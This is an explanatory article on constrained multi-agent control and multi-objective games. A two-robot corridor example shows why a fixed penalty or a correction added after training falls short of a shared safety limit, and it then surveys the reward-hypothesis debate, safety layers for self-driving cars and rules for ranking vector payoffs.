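# Combining several objectives with safety constraints when multiple agents act strategically

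## The problem and the terms it uses

Constrained multi-agent control concerns systems in which several decision-makers act at once, each pursuing its own goals, while their joint behaviour must stay within fixed limits. Cars on the same road must not hit each other. Power producers share transmission lines of limited capacity, and countries under a climate agreement have to keep their combined emissions below a cap. *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour, 2025) lists all three as cases where the actions allowed to one party depend on what the others do. Work on such problems draws on game theory, control theory and reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. These fields often use different names for the same thing, but a very small example is enough to define most of the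 terms.

### Two robots in one corridor

Two delivery robots use the same narrow corridor. On every trip, each robot goes either slow or fast without knowing what the other will do. The operator scores each trip and gives both robots the same reward: 3 if both go slow, 4 if both go fast, and 2 if their speeds differ, because the faster robot then gets stuck behind the slower one. When both go fast, they also have one near miss. The operator tolerates at most one near miss every two trips on average, so the expected number per trip may not exceed 1/2. The numbers come from *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023), which presents them as two matrices without the robot example.

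| | Robot 2 slow | Robot 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 slow | reward 3, no near miss | reward 2, no near miss |
| Robot 1 fast | reward 2, no near miss | reward 4, one near miss |

Each robot is an *agent*, meaning that it chooses actions and has at least one *objective*, a quantity it tries to make large. Here the two robots share one objective, the reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The corridor has only one situation, so a robot's policy is a single number, its probability of going fast. This probability is $p$ for Robot 1 and $q$ for Robot 2, and the pair $(p, q)$ is a *joint policy*.

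The robots follow *independent policies* if each randomises by itself, as though it tossed its own coin. Both then go fast with probability $pq$, which is also the expected number of near misses. The *expected return* is the average reward that a joint policy brings in:

$$R(p,q) = 3(1-p)(1-q) + 2p(1-q) + 2(1-p)q + 4pq = 3 - p - q + 3pq.$$

The robots earn less when they choose their speeds independently than when they share a signal. Suppose a lamp at the corridor entrance turned green on half of all trips, and both robots went fast on green and slow on red. They would have a near miss on half their trips, exactly at the limit, and earn 3.5 on average. Alatur and colleagues give the best pair of independent policies within the limit, in which each robot goes fast with probability of about 0.707, for a return of about 3.09. The return is lower because the robots choose different speeds on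 about 41% of trips and earn only 2 on those. Many real systems have no such shared signal. In *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a method for training teams under a safety limit, each agent picks its action from its own observations, and the joint policy is the product of the individual ones.

The near-miss limit is a *constraint*, a condition that behaviour must meet however much that reduces reward. It is a *shared constraint* because whether it is met depends on both robots' actions together; $p$ alone does not determine whether $pq \le 1/2$. A cap on Robot 1's battery use would not be shared, at least if Robot 2 had no effect on it. A joint policy that meets every constraint is a *feasible policy*. Always going slow is feasible and earns 3. Always going fast earns 4, the highest possible return, but is infeasible because it causes a near miss on every trip, twice what the operator allows.

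The robots might settle on a *Nash equilibrium*, a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Without the limit on near misses, "both slow" and "both fast" are both equilibria, worth 3 and 4 respectively. If Robot 2 always goes slow, Robot 1 earns 3 by going slow and 2 by going fast. If Robot 2 always goes fast, Robot 1 earns 4 by going fast and 2 by going slow. The same holds with the robots swapped. Even agents with identical objectives can therefore settle on the worse of two equilibria, and in this case the better one breaks the limit. When the limit applies, the definition considers only policy changes that stay within it, and the equilibrium is called a *generalised Nash equilibrium*.

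### The general problem

Most tasks involve more than one decision, and the standard model for them is a *Markov game*. At each step the system is in some state, such as the robots' positions and the charge left in their batteries, and every agent chooses an action. The current state and the joint action determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that earlier states and actions have no further effect. Lloyd Shapley introduced these models in the early 1950s as stochastic games. The corridor is about the smallest possible Markov game, with one state and one step.

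Write $\pi_i$ for the policy of agent $i$ and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of all the others. Let $s_t$ be the state and $a_t$ the joint action at step $t$, let $r_i$ be agent $i$'s reward, and let $c_j$ be the cost that constraint $j$ keeps below the limit $d_j$. Over a task of $H$ steps, and given $\pi_{-i}$, each agent $i$ faces the problem

$$\max_{\pi_i}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\pi_{-i}}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_i(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\pi_{-i}}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_j(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d_j,\quad j=1,\dots,k.$$

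Each agent has one such problem, and all of them must be solved at the same time. Both averages depend on every agent's policy, but agent $i$ controls only $\pi_i$. The corridor has $H=1$, a single constraint ($k=1$) and $d_1=1/2$.

Papers set up the problem differently. *SafeDiSTL* uses the cooperative version, with one reward for the whole team and a single cost budget per episode. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (Das, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent its own reward and uses long-run averages instead of a fixed number of steps. Its example has two hunters on a grid. Either can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes both, and each must rest for a certain share of the time. Each hunter's reward depends on what the other does, but each can obey the resting rule alone, which is roughly the reverse of the difficulty in the corridor.

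Ni and colleagues also let each agent have its own constraints, any of which may depend on what the other agents do. Suppose Robot 1 carries glass, and the near-miss limit applies only to Robot 1. Robot 2 can now go fast on every trip without breaking any of its own constraints, and Robot 1 has to go slow at least half the time to stay within its limit. When all agents share the same constraints, as in the original corridor, one agent cannot push another over a limit without exceeding it too.

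### What strategic behaviour adds

With a single agent, the display above is an ordinary optimisation problem. When a second agent is added, each must also forecast what the other will do. Dasgupta and Maskin (2015), in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem*, illustrate this with car makers. General Motors has to anticipate Ford, which is also anticipating General Motors, so each must forecast the other's forecasts, and so on to higher and higher levels. Nash's idea of equilibrium avoids this regress. If every player expects the others to play their part of an equilibrium, each does best by playing its own part, so the forecasts are correct. For example, drivers are in an equilibrium when they keep to the right because they expect oncoming drivers to do the same.

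In the corridor, Robot 2's policy affects both Robot 1's expected return and which policies Robot 1 is allowed to use. Collecting the terms in $p$ gives an expected return of $(3-q) + p(3q-1)$, so going fast more often raises that return if $q$ is above 1/3 and lowers it if $q$ is below 1/3. Robot 1 may use any policy as long as $q$ is at most 1/2. If Robot 2 goes fast on 80% of trips, Robot 1 may go fast on at most 62.5%, and if Robot 2 always goes fast, Robot 1 may do so on at most half.

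The ordinary definition of a game fixes each agent's set of options, regardless of what the others do. Gérard Debreu's *A social equilibrium existence theorem*, first published in 1952, lets the actions of all the other agents determine the subset from which an agent may choose. Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of a supermarket shopper, who can only pick a basket within her budget. Her budget depends on what her employer pays and on prices that everyone's buying and selling helps to set.

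If both robots choose at the same moment, it is unclear how Robot 1 could know which policies it is allowed. The economist Tatsuro Ichiishi objected in 1983 that a player must know the others' strategies to know its own options, while the others are in the same position. He concluded that this was a "pseudo-game", useful only as a tool for proving theorems. Facchinei and Kanzow (2007), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, quote the objection and find it too narrow. They argue that designers can use the model to choose rules or taxes, and that players may well have some mechanism that keeps the constraints satisfied. One of their examples is a telephone cable whose internet lines interfere with each other. The model treats each line as a player that minimises its own transmission power while keeping up a minimum data rate, but a single decision-maker computes the equilibrium and sets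 the power levels.

That reply works well for the corridor, where one operator can compute $p$ and $q$ in advance and install them, but less well when the agents belong to different people.

Two cars have to merge into one lane, and each driver wants to go first. If both push ahead they crash, and if both hold back they both lose time, so each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. As with the robots, there are two equilibria, but the robots both prefer the same one, while each driver prefers the one in which they go first.

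In their survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, Lin and Tian (2025) call merging from a ramp a classic setting for a two-player game between self-interested drivers. Their sample payoffs do not illustrate this very well, because one car should yield whatever the other does. That car gets 2 or 5 for yielding and 1 or 3 for accelerating, depending on whether the other merges early or late. Lin and Tian add that choices that are best regardless of what others do are rare in realistic traffic.

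*Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (2025) simulates a merge between two cars. Each car has a number for how aggressively it drives, meaning how much weight it puts on keeping a safe distance. When both cars know both numbers, the merging car yields to the more aggressive one and they don't collide. When the cars have to infer each other's number as they drive, they collide if a car treats the other as an expert with nothing left to learn, because its estimates go wrong. If it allows for the other car learning too, they merge safely from the same starting positions. A plan that is safe against one kind of driver can thus be unsafe against another.

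Engineers usually write collision avoidance into such games as a shared constraint. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026), which treats highway merging as a standard benchmark, represents each car's outline with two circles and requires a minimum distance between the circles of different cars. This is stricter than the corridor's limit, which applies only on average. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests in which an autonomous Renault Zoé crossed and merged at a real intersection without traffic lights. The researchers modelled each encounter as a two-player game with shared safety constraints, and the solver converged in under 50 milliseconds. They left games with more than two cars to future work.

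### Where the framework comes from

The constrained Markov game combines earlier work in economics with work on the control of queues and networks. In economics, Debreu's theorem of 1952 let each player have its own constraints, but assumed that every player always has some permitted option, whatever the others do. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that equilibria exist when the players share their constraints, and that there is only one under a stronger condition on the payoffs. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, point out that Rosen's proof requires the feasible set to be jointly convex, so that any blend of two feasible joint policies is also feasible. The corridor example does not meet this requirement, because the pairs $(1, 1/2)$ and $(1/2, 1)$ are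 both exactly at the limit, while the point halfway between them, $(3/4, 3/4)$, exceeds it with 9/16 of a near miss per trip. The work on queues and networks considers a single decision-maker who acts over time and has several objectives. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, minimised one cost while holding the others under fixed limits, with delays, loss probabilities and throughput as the typical quantities. In 2000 Altman and Adam Shwartz combined the two approaches in constrained Markov games, in which several agents, each with its own costs and limits, act in a changing environment. They proved that an equilibrium exists if every agent can meet its own constraints with room to spare, whatever the others do. Ni and colleagues consider this condition often unrealistic. The two robots satisfy it because either can reduce the near misses to zero by going slow, but a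 car in dense traffic usually has no move that guarantees nobody will hit it.

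## Why adding safety after maximising utility falls short

To keep the corridor robots within the near-miss limit, an operator could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each near miss during training, or train the robots for reward alone and slow them down afterwards. With the corridor's payoffs, neither shortcut achieves the best return possible within the limit.

That best return follows from the formula for $R(p,q)$. Suppose the robots have $m = pq$ near misses per trip. Their return is then $3 + 3m - (p+q)$, so for a given $m$ it is highest when $p+q$ is smallest. Two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, which gives $p = q = \sqrt{m}$ and

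$$R = 3 - 2\sqrt{m} + 3m.$$

This starts at 3 when there are no near misses, falls to about 2.67, and rises above 3 again only when $m$ exceeds 4/9. At the limit of 1/2 it equals $4.5 - \sqrt{2}$, the 3.09 given for the corridor, with $p = q = \sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.707. The gain over always going slow is small and exists only because the limit is above 4/9. If the operator tolerated only 0.4 near misses per trip, both robots should always go slow.

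### A fixed penalty per near miss

With a penalty of $\lambda$ per near miss, the robots maximise

$$3 - p - q + (3-\lambda)pq.$$

For any fixed $q$, the score is linear in $p$, so Robot 1 has a best choice that is either fully slow or fully fast, and the same is true for Robot 2. One of the pure combinations therefore gives the highest score: 3 for both slow, 2 for different speeds, or $4-\lambda$ for both fast. Both robots go fast and have a near miss on every trip if the penalty $\lambda$ is below 1, and both go slow and earn 3 if it is above 1.

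| Penalty per near miss | Both slow | Each fast with probability 0.707 | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.84 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.59 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.34 | 2.5 |

No other penalty helps. The policies in the middle column have half a near miss per trip, so they score $3.09 - \lambda/2$. The average score of "both slow" and "both fast" is $3.5 - \lambda/2$, so for any $\lambda$, at least one of those two scores at least 0.41 higher than the middle-column policies. Alatur and colleagues chose these payoffs to demonstrate this shortfall, called the duality gap, and point out that solving the penalised problem can produce a policy that breaks the limit.

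The robots also have to learn the best combination, which makes the penalty harder to choose. "Both fast" stops being the best outcome at a penalty of 1, but it remains an equilibrium up to a penalty of 2, because a robot that slows down alone earns only 2. At a penalty of 1.5, two robots used to going fast would continue to do so, each earning 2.5 after the penalty, although each would earn 3 if both went slow.

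The 0.707 policies form an equilibrium only when the penalty is about 1.59, because each robot is then indifferent between its two speeds. This equilibrium is very fragile because the robots' score rises if both go fast slightly more often or slightly less often, so learning pushes them away from it in one direction or the other.

A milder version of the problem arises with a single agent. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example with a main reward and a second reward whose average may not fall below zero. The agent sometimes starts on the right, where it gets 1 on both rewards. Otherwise it starts on the left and can either stay, which gives 0 on both, or move right, which gives 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. If it starts on the left in three quarters of runs, the best policy that meets the constraint moves in a third of those runs. If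 the two rewards are instead added with equal weight, moving and staying both give 0, so always moving, never moving and moving a third of the time all score the same. Maximising the sum therefore does not single out the best policy under the constraint.

In that example, the best policy ties for first place. In the corridor, a lamp that signalled both robots to go fast on half of all trips would also tie, with a penalty of 1, but the best independent policies score 2.59 and do not tie.

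Szepesvári also argues for penalties on the grounds that randomised policies are hard to defend to customers or accident investigators, so an operator may well insist on deterministic ones. The best deterministic option within the corridor's limit is for both robots to go slow, and a penalty above 2 makes that the only equilibrium.

### Correcting the robots after training

Suppose the operator trains for reward alone and gets two robots that always go fast, earning 4 per trip. To bring near misses down to the limit, the operator then makes Robot 1 go slow on a random half of its trips. On those trips it holds up Robot 2 and they earn 2, while on the others they still earn 4. The average is 3, with half a near miss per trip. Two robots that had gone slow from the start would also have earned 3, with no near misses.

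Slowing Robot 1 alone can't do better than this, because with Robot 2 always fast, the return is $2 + 2p$ and the limit requires $p \le 1/2$. Further training doesn't help either if each robot adjusts by itself and stays within the limit. Robot 1 would gain by going fast more often, but that would break the limit. Robot 2 would lose by slowing down, since at $p = 1/2$ its return rises with $q$. The corrected pair $(1/2, 1)$ is therefore a generalised Nash equilibrium, though a poor one.

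The loss comes from changing one robot's behaviour while the other keeps a policy that suited its old partner, not from making the correction after training. If the operator slowed each robot independently on about 29% of its trips, the pair would follow exactly the best independent policies and earn 3.09. But to choose the right correction for both robots, the operator has to solve the constrained problem, and in a system with many agents and states that is no easier after training than before it.

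### When accidents are rare

Near misses in the corridor are frequent, so robots learning by trial and error receive the penalty often. Serious road accidents are rare, which creates a further problem for a penalty. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) analysed this problem in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, using the example of a car learning to overtake. An overtaking attempt without an accident earns a reward between −1 and 1, depending on how well it goes. An accident happens with probability $\delta$ and earns $-r$, so the designer must decide how large to make $r$.

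If accidents have probability $\delta$ and penalty $r$, they lower the average reward by $\delta r$. The three researchers give $\delta = 10^{-9}$ as an example of a desirable level. With a penalty of a million, the reduction is then only 0.001, and a reckless policy could make up for it by completing one more overtake in every thousand attempts. For the penalty to matter, $r$ has to be much larger than $1/\delta$.

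A penalty of that size makes the reward extremely noisy. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Accidents alone contribute $\delta r^2$ to the average square, and the average reward cannot be further from zero than $\delta r + (1-\delta)$. Hence

$$\operatorname{Var}[R] \;\ge\; \delta r^2 - \big(\delta r + 1 - \delta\big)^2 \;\approx\; \delta r^2,$$

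where the approximation holds for tiny $\delta$ and $r \ge 1/\delta$. With $r = 10^{10}$, accidents cost 10 per attempt, more than any overtake could repay. The variance is then about $10^{11}$ and the standard deviation about 316,000, in a problem where good and bad driving normally differ by at most 2. To estimate the average reward with a standard error of 0.1, the learner would need around $10^{13}$ attempts. It also needs a billion attempts, on average, before it sees its first accident. At 25 seconds each, the length of the merging episodes that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used, a billion attempts would take about 800 years of driving.

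The argument dates from 2016 and assumes that the learner samples ordinary driving. Simulators can run many episodes in parallel, and engineers can stage dangerous situations more often than they normally occur, then correct for the difference. This avoids much of the sampling problem if the simulated drivers behave like real ones. Replacing the penalty with a limit on the average number of accidents does not help much, because distinguishing a rate of one in a billion from two in a billion still takes billions of ordinary episodes.

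Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead impose a condition that the car can check at every moment. They split the driving policy into two parts. A trained network chooses what they call desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to each nearby car, go first or keep a distance. A planner that involves no learning then looks for the path over the next second that best fits these desires, considering only paths that stay on the road and keep clear of where it expects the other cars to be. The planner can calculate the distance to the next car on every trip, so checking whether the rule works doesn't require waiting for accidents.

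They tested this design on a double merge, in which cars from two roads cross into each other's lanes. The test used proprietary software and included no competing method, and they present it only as a demonstration. The variance calculation supports their design much more strongly than the driving results do.

### Whether one reward can express the goal

The penalty fails in the corridor because maximising a weighted sum never selects a point that lies below the straight line between two other available points. On a chart with near misses along the bottom and return up the side, "both slow" is at (0, 3) and "both fast" is at (1, 4). The line between them passes through 3.5 at the limit, and the best independent policies, at 3.09, lie below it. Whatever the size of the penalty, one of the two ends scores higher than those policies. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) raises the same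 problem for the training of large AI models. It also makes the more basic objection that, in a weighted sum, enough extra helpfulness can make up for a breach of privacy or safety that no gain should be able to offset.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, takes the opposite view. His *reward hypothesis* is that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes that an agent maximising even a simple reward in a rich enough environment would come to show perception, language and social intelligence. The paper treats other agents as part of that environment and notes that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. A footnote separates the paper's claim, about which abilities arise, from Sutton's hypothesis, about which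 goals a reward can represent. Only Sutton's hypothesis bears directly on whether a reward can stand in for a safety limit.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied with the point about weighted sums and several others. A strict priority, such as "safety first, and speed only to break ties", cannot be expressed as a single number. A Nash equilibrium always exists in games where each agent has one objective, but may not exist when agents have several. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when its users change their priorities, and it can explain a bad decision by showing the trade-off it made. They also worry that *Reward is enough* calls for general AI without discussing safety. In one of that paper's examples, an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects ends up building technologies and a corporation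 to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

Part of this disagreement is about words, because any rule an agent uses to compare its options could be described as one more complicated objective. The narrower mathematical question is whether a reward given at each step, depending only on the current state and action, can rank policies in the same order as the goal does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that for several objectives it can do so only if the goal is a weighted sum of them. Such a reward cannot express "maximise one reward while keeping another above a threshold", except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. It also cannot express an instruction like "always be able to return to the start", which concerns what the agent could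 have done as well as what it did.

Skalse and Abate's result requires the reward to rank every policy correctly. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy the best, a suitable reward exists for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. They require the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to order the imperfect policies that training does find. That seems right for safety, where a policy slightly over the limit can earn a very high reward. But the corridor's best independent policies fail even the weaker test. For any reward on the two robots' joint action, the expected reward is again linear in each robot's probability, so some pure combination always does at least as well as 0.707 each. A reward tied to a shared trip counter could have both robots go fast on every second trip, but the counter would then coordinate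 them as the lamp does.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) list five conditions on preferences and prove that a step-by-step reward matching those preferences exists if and only if all five hold. Goals with constraints can break the condition of *independence*, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses the choice between them. In the example of the corridor with its lamp, "always slow" beats "always fast" because "always fast" breaks the limit. Mixing each option half and half with "always slow" leaves the first unchanged, so it still earns 3. The second becomes "fast on half of all trips", which meets the limit and earns 3.5, so it is now the better option.

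Bowling and colleagues present this as neither confirming nor refuting the hypothesis. The reversal could be read as a sign that the operator's goal is incoherent or that independence is too strong a requirement. An operator who cares about near misses for their own sake, and considers each one equally bad, should probably have used a penalty rather than a limit. But a legal cap or a risk budget does behave like the corridor's limit, and an engineer who has to respect one cannot dismiss it as irrational.

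Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, also co-wrote *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which proves that some tasks have no suitable reward and gives efficient procedures for checking whether a given task has one. Singh also worked with Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues on *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021). It shows that no fixed reward captures a class of single-agent problems that includes constrained ones, but that such a problem can be turned into a game in which one player picks the policy and the other keeps changing the reward.

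Later contributions have mostly narrowed the question. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends that researchers stay open to other ways of describing goals, since a reward rules out goals that nobody can compare or measure on one scale. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, concede that having many objectives is not a problem in itself, because a fixed formula can combine hunger, thirst and temperature into one number. They think the difficulty is that many biological drives set a limit to stay within rather than a quantity to maximise. For example, an animal may need to gather food while keeping its risk of death within a limit. Like the robots, it may do best by randomising, for instance by foraging half the time.

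### A separate safety layer

The planner of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is an early example of a separate safety layer, a component outside the learned policy that has final control over what the system does. It is attractive mainly because engineers can verify it without trusting or understanding the learned part. The planner returns only paths that satisfy its rules, whatever the network outputs, so an inspector can concentrate on the rules and the code that enforces them.

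The same layer can also serve many policies. The three researchers' next paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), proposed minimum safety requirements for every self-driving car. Mobileye, the driver-assistance company that promotes this approach, says in *Implementing the RSS Model* that the model can be applied to any driving policy and that it expects the model to lead to a formal seal of safety. An auditor could then check one written standard instead of each manufacturer's neural network. Outside driving, *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* likewise suggests moving some checks out of the reward and into specialised evaluators or safeguards that act while the system is in use.

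With a layer of this kind, no amount of reward can compensate for breaking a rule, and the rules don't have to be encoded in the reward. The layer also avoids the noise from rare accidents, provided that its rules concern things it can check at each step.

Adding a safety layer after training does not solve the coordination problem. Suppose the layer slows one robot whenever both are about to go fast in the corridor. Robots trained without it will propose going fast on every trip, and the layer will slow one of them each time. They will have no near misses but will earn 2, when they could have earned 3 by both going slow. Training with the layer in place changes the return to $2 + (1-p)(1-q)$, which is highest when both go slow. But a robot whose partner always proposes going fast earns 2 whatever it does, so the pair will find the better outcome only if both sometimes try going slow.

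Silver and colleagues make a related argument against building a system from parts with their own goals, because someone then has to work out how the parts fit together, whereas an agent with one goal learns this as it goes. Their example is the game-playing program AlphaZero, which learned Go from wins and losses alone, while earlier programs had great trouble combining separate modules for openings, tactics and endgames. The corridor example partly supports this argument, but a layer with enough authority can also improve coordination. If the layer could slow both robots at once, and did so on half of all trips, it would replace the lamp and the robots would earn 3.5.

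The other agents also remain a problem. Mobileye claims that a car using its model will never *cause* an accident, but this doesn't cover how often other drivers will hit it. The 2016 planner avoids the paths it predicts for other cars, so a proof about the planner depends on the accuracy of those predictions. Other drivers may also learn how the safety layer behaves. If a car always brakes when someone pushes in front of it, other drivers at a merge have good reason to push in, and the car stays safe but waits a long time.

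Some misconduct is also hard to recognise from a single action. Vamplew and colleagues describe software agents that trade home-generated electricity for their owners and should not manipulate the market or make bluff bids, even where that would raise their reward. A safety layer can easily reject a bid above a price cap, but a bluff may look like an ordinary bid, and detecting it would require information about the household's actual needs.

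## Writing down several objectives for each agent

The corridor robots have one objective and one limit, but an agent often has several objectives. A delivery robot may have to be quick, save battery and leave room for pedestrians. Game theorists represent this with a *vector payoff*, a list with one number for each objective. In the corridor, "both fast" could have the payoff (4, −1), meaning a reward of 4 and one near miss, while "both slow" could have (3, 0). Each outcome is better on one number and worse on the other, so the agents also need a rule for ranking such lists.

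### Four ways to rank payoffs

A *weighted sum* multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The rate of exchange is constant, so if the first near miss subtracts 1.5 points of reward, the tenth does too. The designer supplies only the weights, but has to know how the units compare. Replacing each list in the table with its weighted total gives an ordinary game, which standard methods can solve. Poor weights often show up as a sudden jump in behaviour, as in the corridor, where a slightly higher penalty can switch the best outcome from "both fast" to "both slow".

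A *utility function* can use any formula to turn the list into one number, normally provided that doing better on an objective never lowers the result. The product or the smaller of two numbers favours balance, which no weighted sum can do. The designer now has to choose a whole formula, and the people the agents work for may not be able to state theirs. *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) mentions the option of asking users to score or rank possible outcomes and fitting a function to their answers. A bad formula is hard to spot in advance, because it may look sensible for each agent alone and cause trouble only when the agents interact.

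A *threshold* sets how much of an objective is good enough. In Rădulescu and colleagues' version, an agent earns some utility if it reaches the required level and nothing otherwise. This suits a requirement such as a minimum battery charge. The designer has to choose the level. If it is so high that no policy reaches it, all policies score zero, and a learning agent cannot tell a near miss from a complete failure. If it is too low, the agent may stop there, because doing better earns nothing extra.

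*Strict priority*, or *lexicographic order*, ranks options by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. The designer can express "safety first" by putting the objectives in order, without setting an exchange rate between them. But exact ties are rare, so the lower objectives seldom affect the choice. A car that puts distance from other cars first would arrive an hour later to gain one more centimetre of clearance. Designers can avoid this by adding a threshold. For example, if any gap above two metres counts as fully safe, speed decides among the options that meet that threshold.

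A single agent optimises its ranked objectives in stages. It finds the best possible value of its first objective, adds a constraint that keeps the objective at that value, optimises the second objective, and continues down the list. *Breaking Exponential Complexity in Games of Ordered Preference* (2026) explains that this is difficult to extend to games because each player's options and results depend on the others' decisions, so the players' stages depend on one another. Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, replace the strict ranking with a series of increasingly tight approximations. In their experiments, the solutions reliably converged to equilibria that respected every player's ranking.

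But such an equilibrium need not exist. *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) gives a game with strict priorities that has no Nash equilibrium even when the players may randomise. For a simpler example, suppose a guard robot checks one of two doors while an intruder tries one. The guard's first priority is to catch the intruder, and its second is to keep its walk short, which favours the nearer left door. If only catching mattered, the only equilibrium would be for both to pick a door by tossing a coin. But then the guard has the same chance of catching the intruder at either door, so its second priority makes it always check the left one. The intruder then switches to the right door, the guard follows, and the intruder switches back, so there is no equilibrium. *On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders* (2021) proposes a different kind of equilibrium, in which a player who gains on one objective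 indirectly loses on a more important one, and constructs such solutions for two-player games.

### Averaging before or after valuing

When outcomes are uncertain, the designer also has to decide whether the agent computes the utility of each outcome and then averages, or averages the outcomes first and then computes the utility. Suppose a robot makes ten deliveries a day and tosses a fair coin each morning to decide which of two hospital wards gets them all. The payoff is (10, 0) or (0, 10), and the utility is the smaller number. The utility is 0 every day, so the average utility is 0, but the average payoff is (5, 5), which has a utility of 5.

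In the literature, turning a list into one number is called scalarising. If $u$ is the utility function and $\mathbf{p}$ the payoff vector, the two criteria are

$$\text{expected scalarised returns (ESR)} = \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{p})], \qquad \text{scalarised expected returns (SER)} = u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{p}]).$$

Rădulescu and colleagues recommend ESR when the result of a single round matters to the user, and SER when the game repeats and the user cares about the average. If the robot delivers meals, ten meals tomorrow don't help a ward that gets none today, so ESR fits. For spare bed linen, SER is probably good enough. The two criteria always agree with a weighted sum, which may be why much of the earlier work on games with several objectives did not distinguish between them.

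The difference matters for safety limits. In the corridor example, suppose the utility equals the reward when near misses are at most 1/2, and zero otherwise. Applying this utility to averages reproduces the operator's limit, but applying it to each trip rules out near misses altogether, since a trip has either none or one.

| Ranking rule in the corridor | Best independent policies | Return | Near misses per trip |
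|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, near miss costs 0.5 | both fast | 4 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, near miss costs 1.5 | both slow | 3 | 0 |
| Threshold of 1/2 on the average | each fast with probability 0.707 | 3.09 | 0.5 |
| Threshold of 1/2 on every trip | both slow | 3 | 0 |
| Strict priority to avoiding near misses | both slow | 3 | 0 |

### A game without an equilibrium

A finite game in which each agent has one objective always has a Nash equilibrium. Rădulescu and colleagues prove that this also holds for vector payoffs under ESR, because each agent can apply its utility function to every cell of the payoff table to obtain an ordinary game. Under SER, an equilibrium may not exist, as they show with a small game in which both agents receive the same payoff vector.

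| | Agent 2 left | Agent 2 middle | Agent 2 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 left | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Agent 1 middle | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Agent 1 right | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

Agent 1's utility is the sum of the squares of the two numbers, which is highest when they are far apart. Agent 2's utility is their product, which is highest when they are equal. The two numbers always add up to 4, so the average payoff has the form $(2+d,\ 2-d)$, and the utilities are

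$$u_1 = (2+d)^2 + (2-d)^2 = 8 + 2d^2, \qquad u_2 = (2+d)(2-d) = 4 - d^2.$$

Let $a$ be Agent 1's probability of going left minus its probability of going right, and let $b$ be the same difference for Agent 2. From the table, $d = a + b$. Agent 2 can always set $b = -a$ to make $d = 0$, so any equilibrium must have $d = 0$, which gives Agent 1 a utility of 8. But Agent 1 can then raise its utility to at least 10 by always going left if $b \geq 0$ and always going right if $b < 0$, since either choice makes $|d| \geq 1$. Therefore, no joint policy is an equilibrium.

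Under ESR the same game does have an equilibrium. Agent 2 always plays middle and Agent 1 plays left or right with equal probability, so each round gives (3, 1) or (1, 3), a utility of 10 for Agent 1 and 3 for Agent 2. Under SER, utility is computed from the average of those rounds, (2, 2), and Agent 1 would gain by always playing left.

A shared signal can also stabilise the game. Suppose Agent 2 is always instructed to play middle, while Agent 1 is instructed to play left three times out of four and right otherwise. If each agent values the average it can expect given its own instruction, neither gains by disobeying. Rădulescu and colleagues think this way of valuing outcomes fits signals that last for a while, such as an electricity price that holds for an hour. If the signal changes every round and only the overall average counts, the game is unstable again.

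How worrying this is depends on the utility functions. *Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems* (Röpke, 2023) summarises later results showing that an equilibrium under SER exists if all the utility functions are *quasiconcave*, which roughly means that agents like averages at least as much as extremes. The smaller-number rule has this property, but Agent 1's sum of squares does not. A designer who can choose all the utility functions can therefore avoid the problem, but one whose agents have to deal with other people's agents cannot.

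### Equilibria that leave every agent worse off

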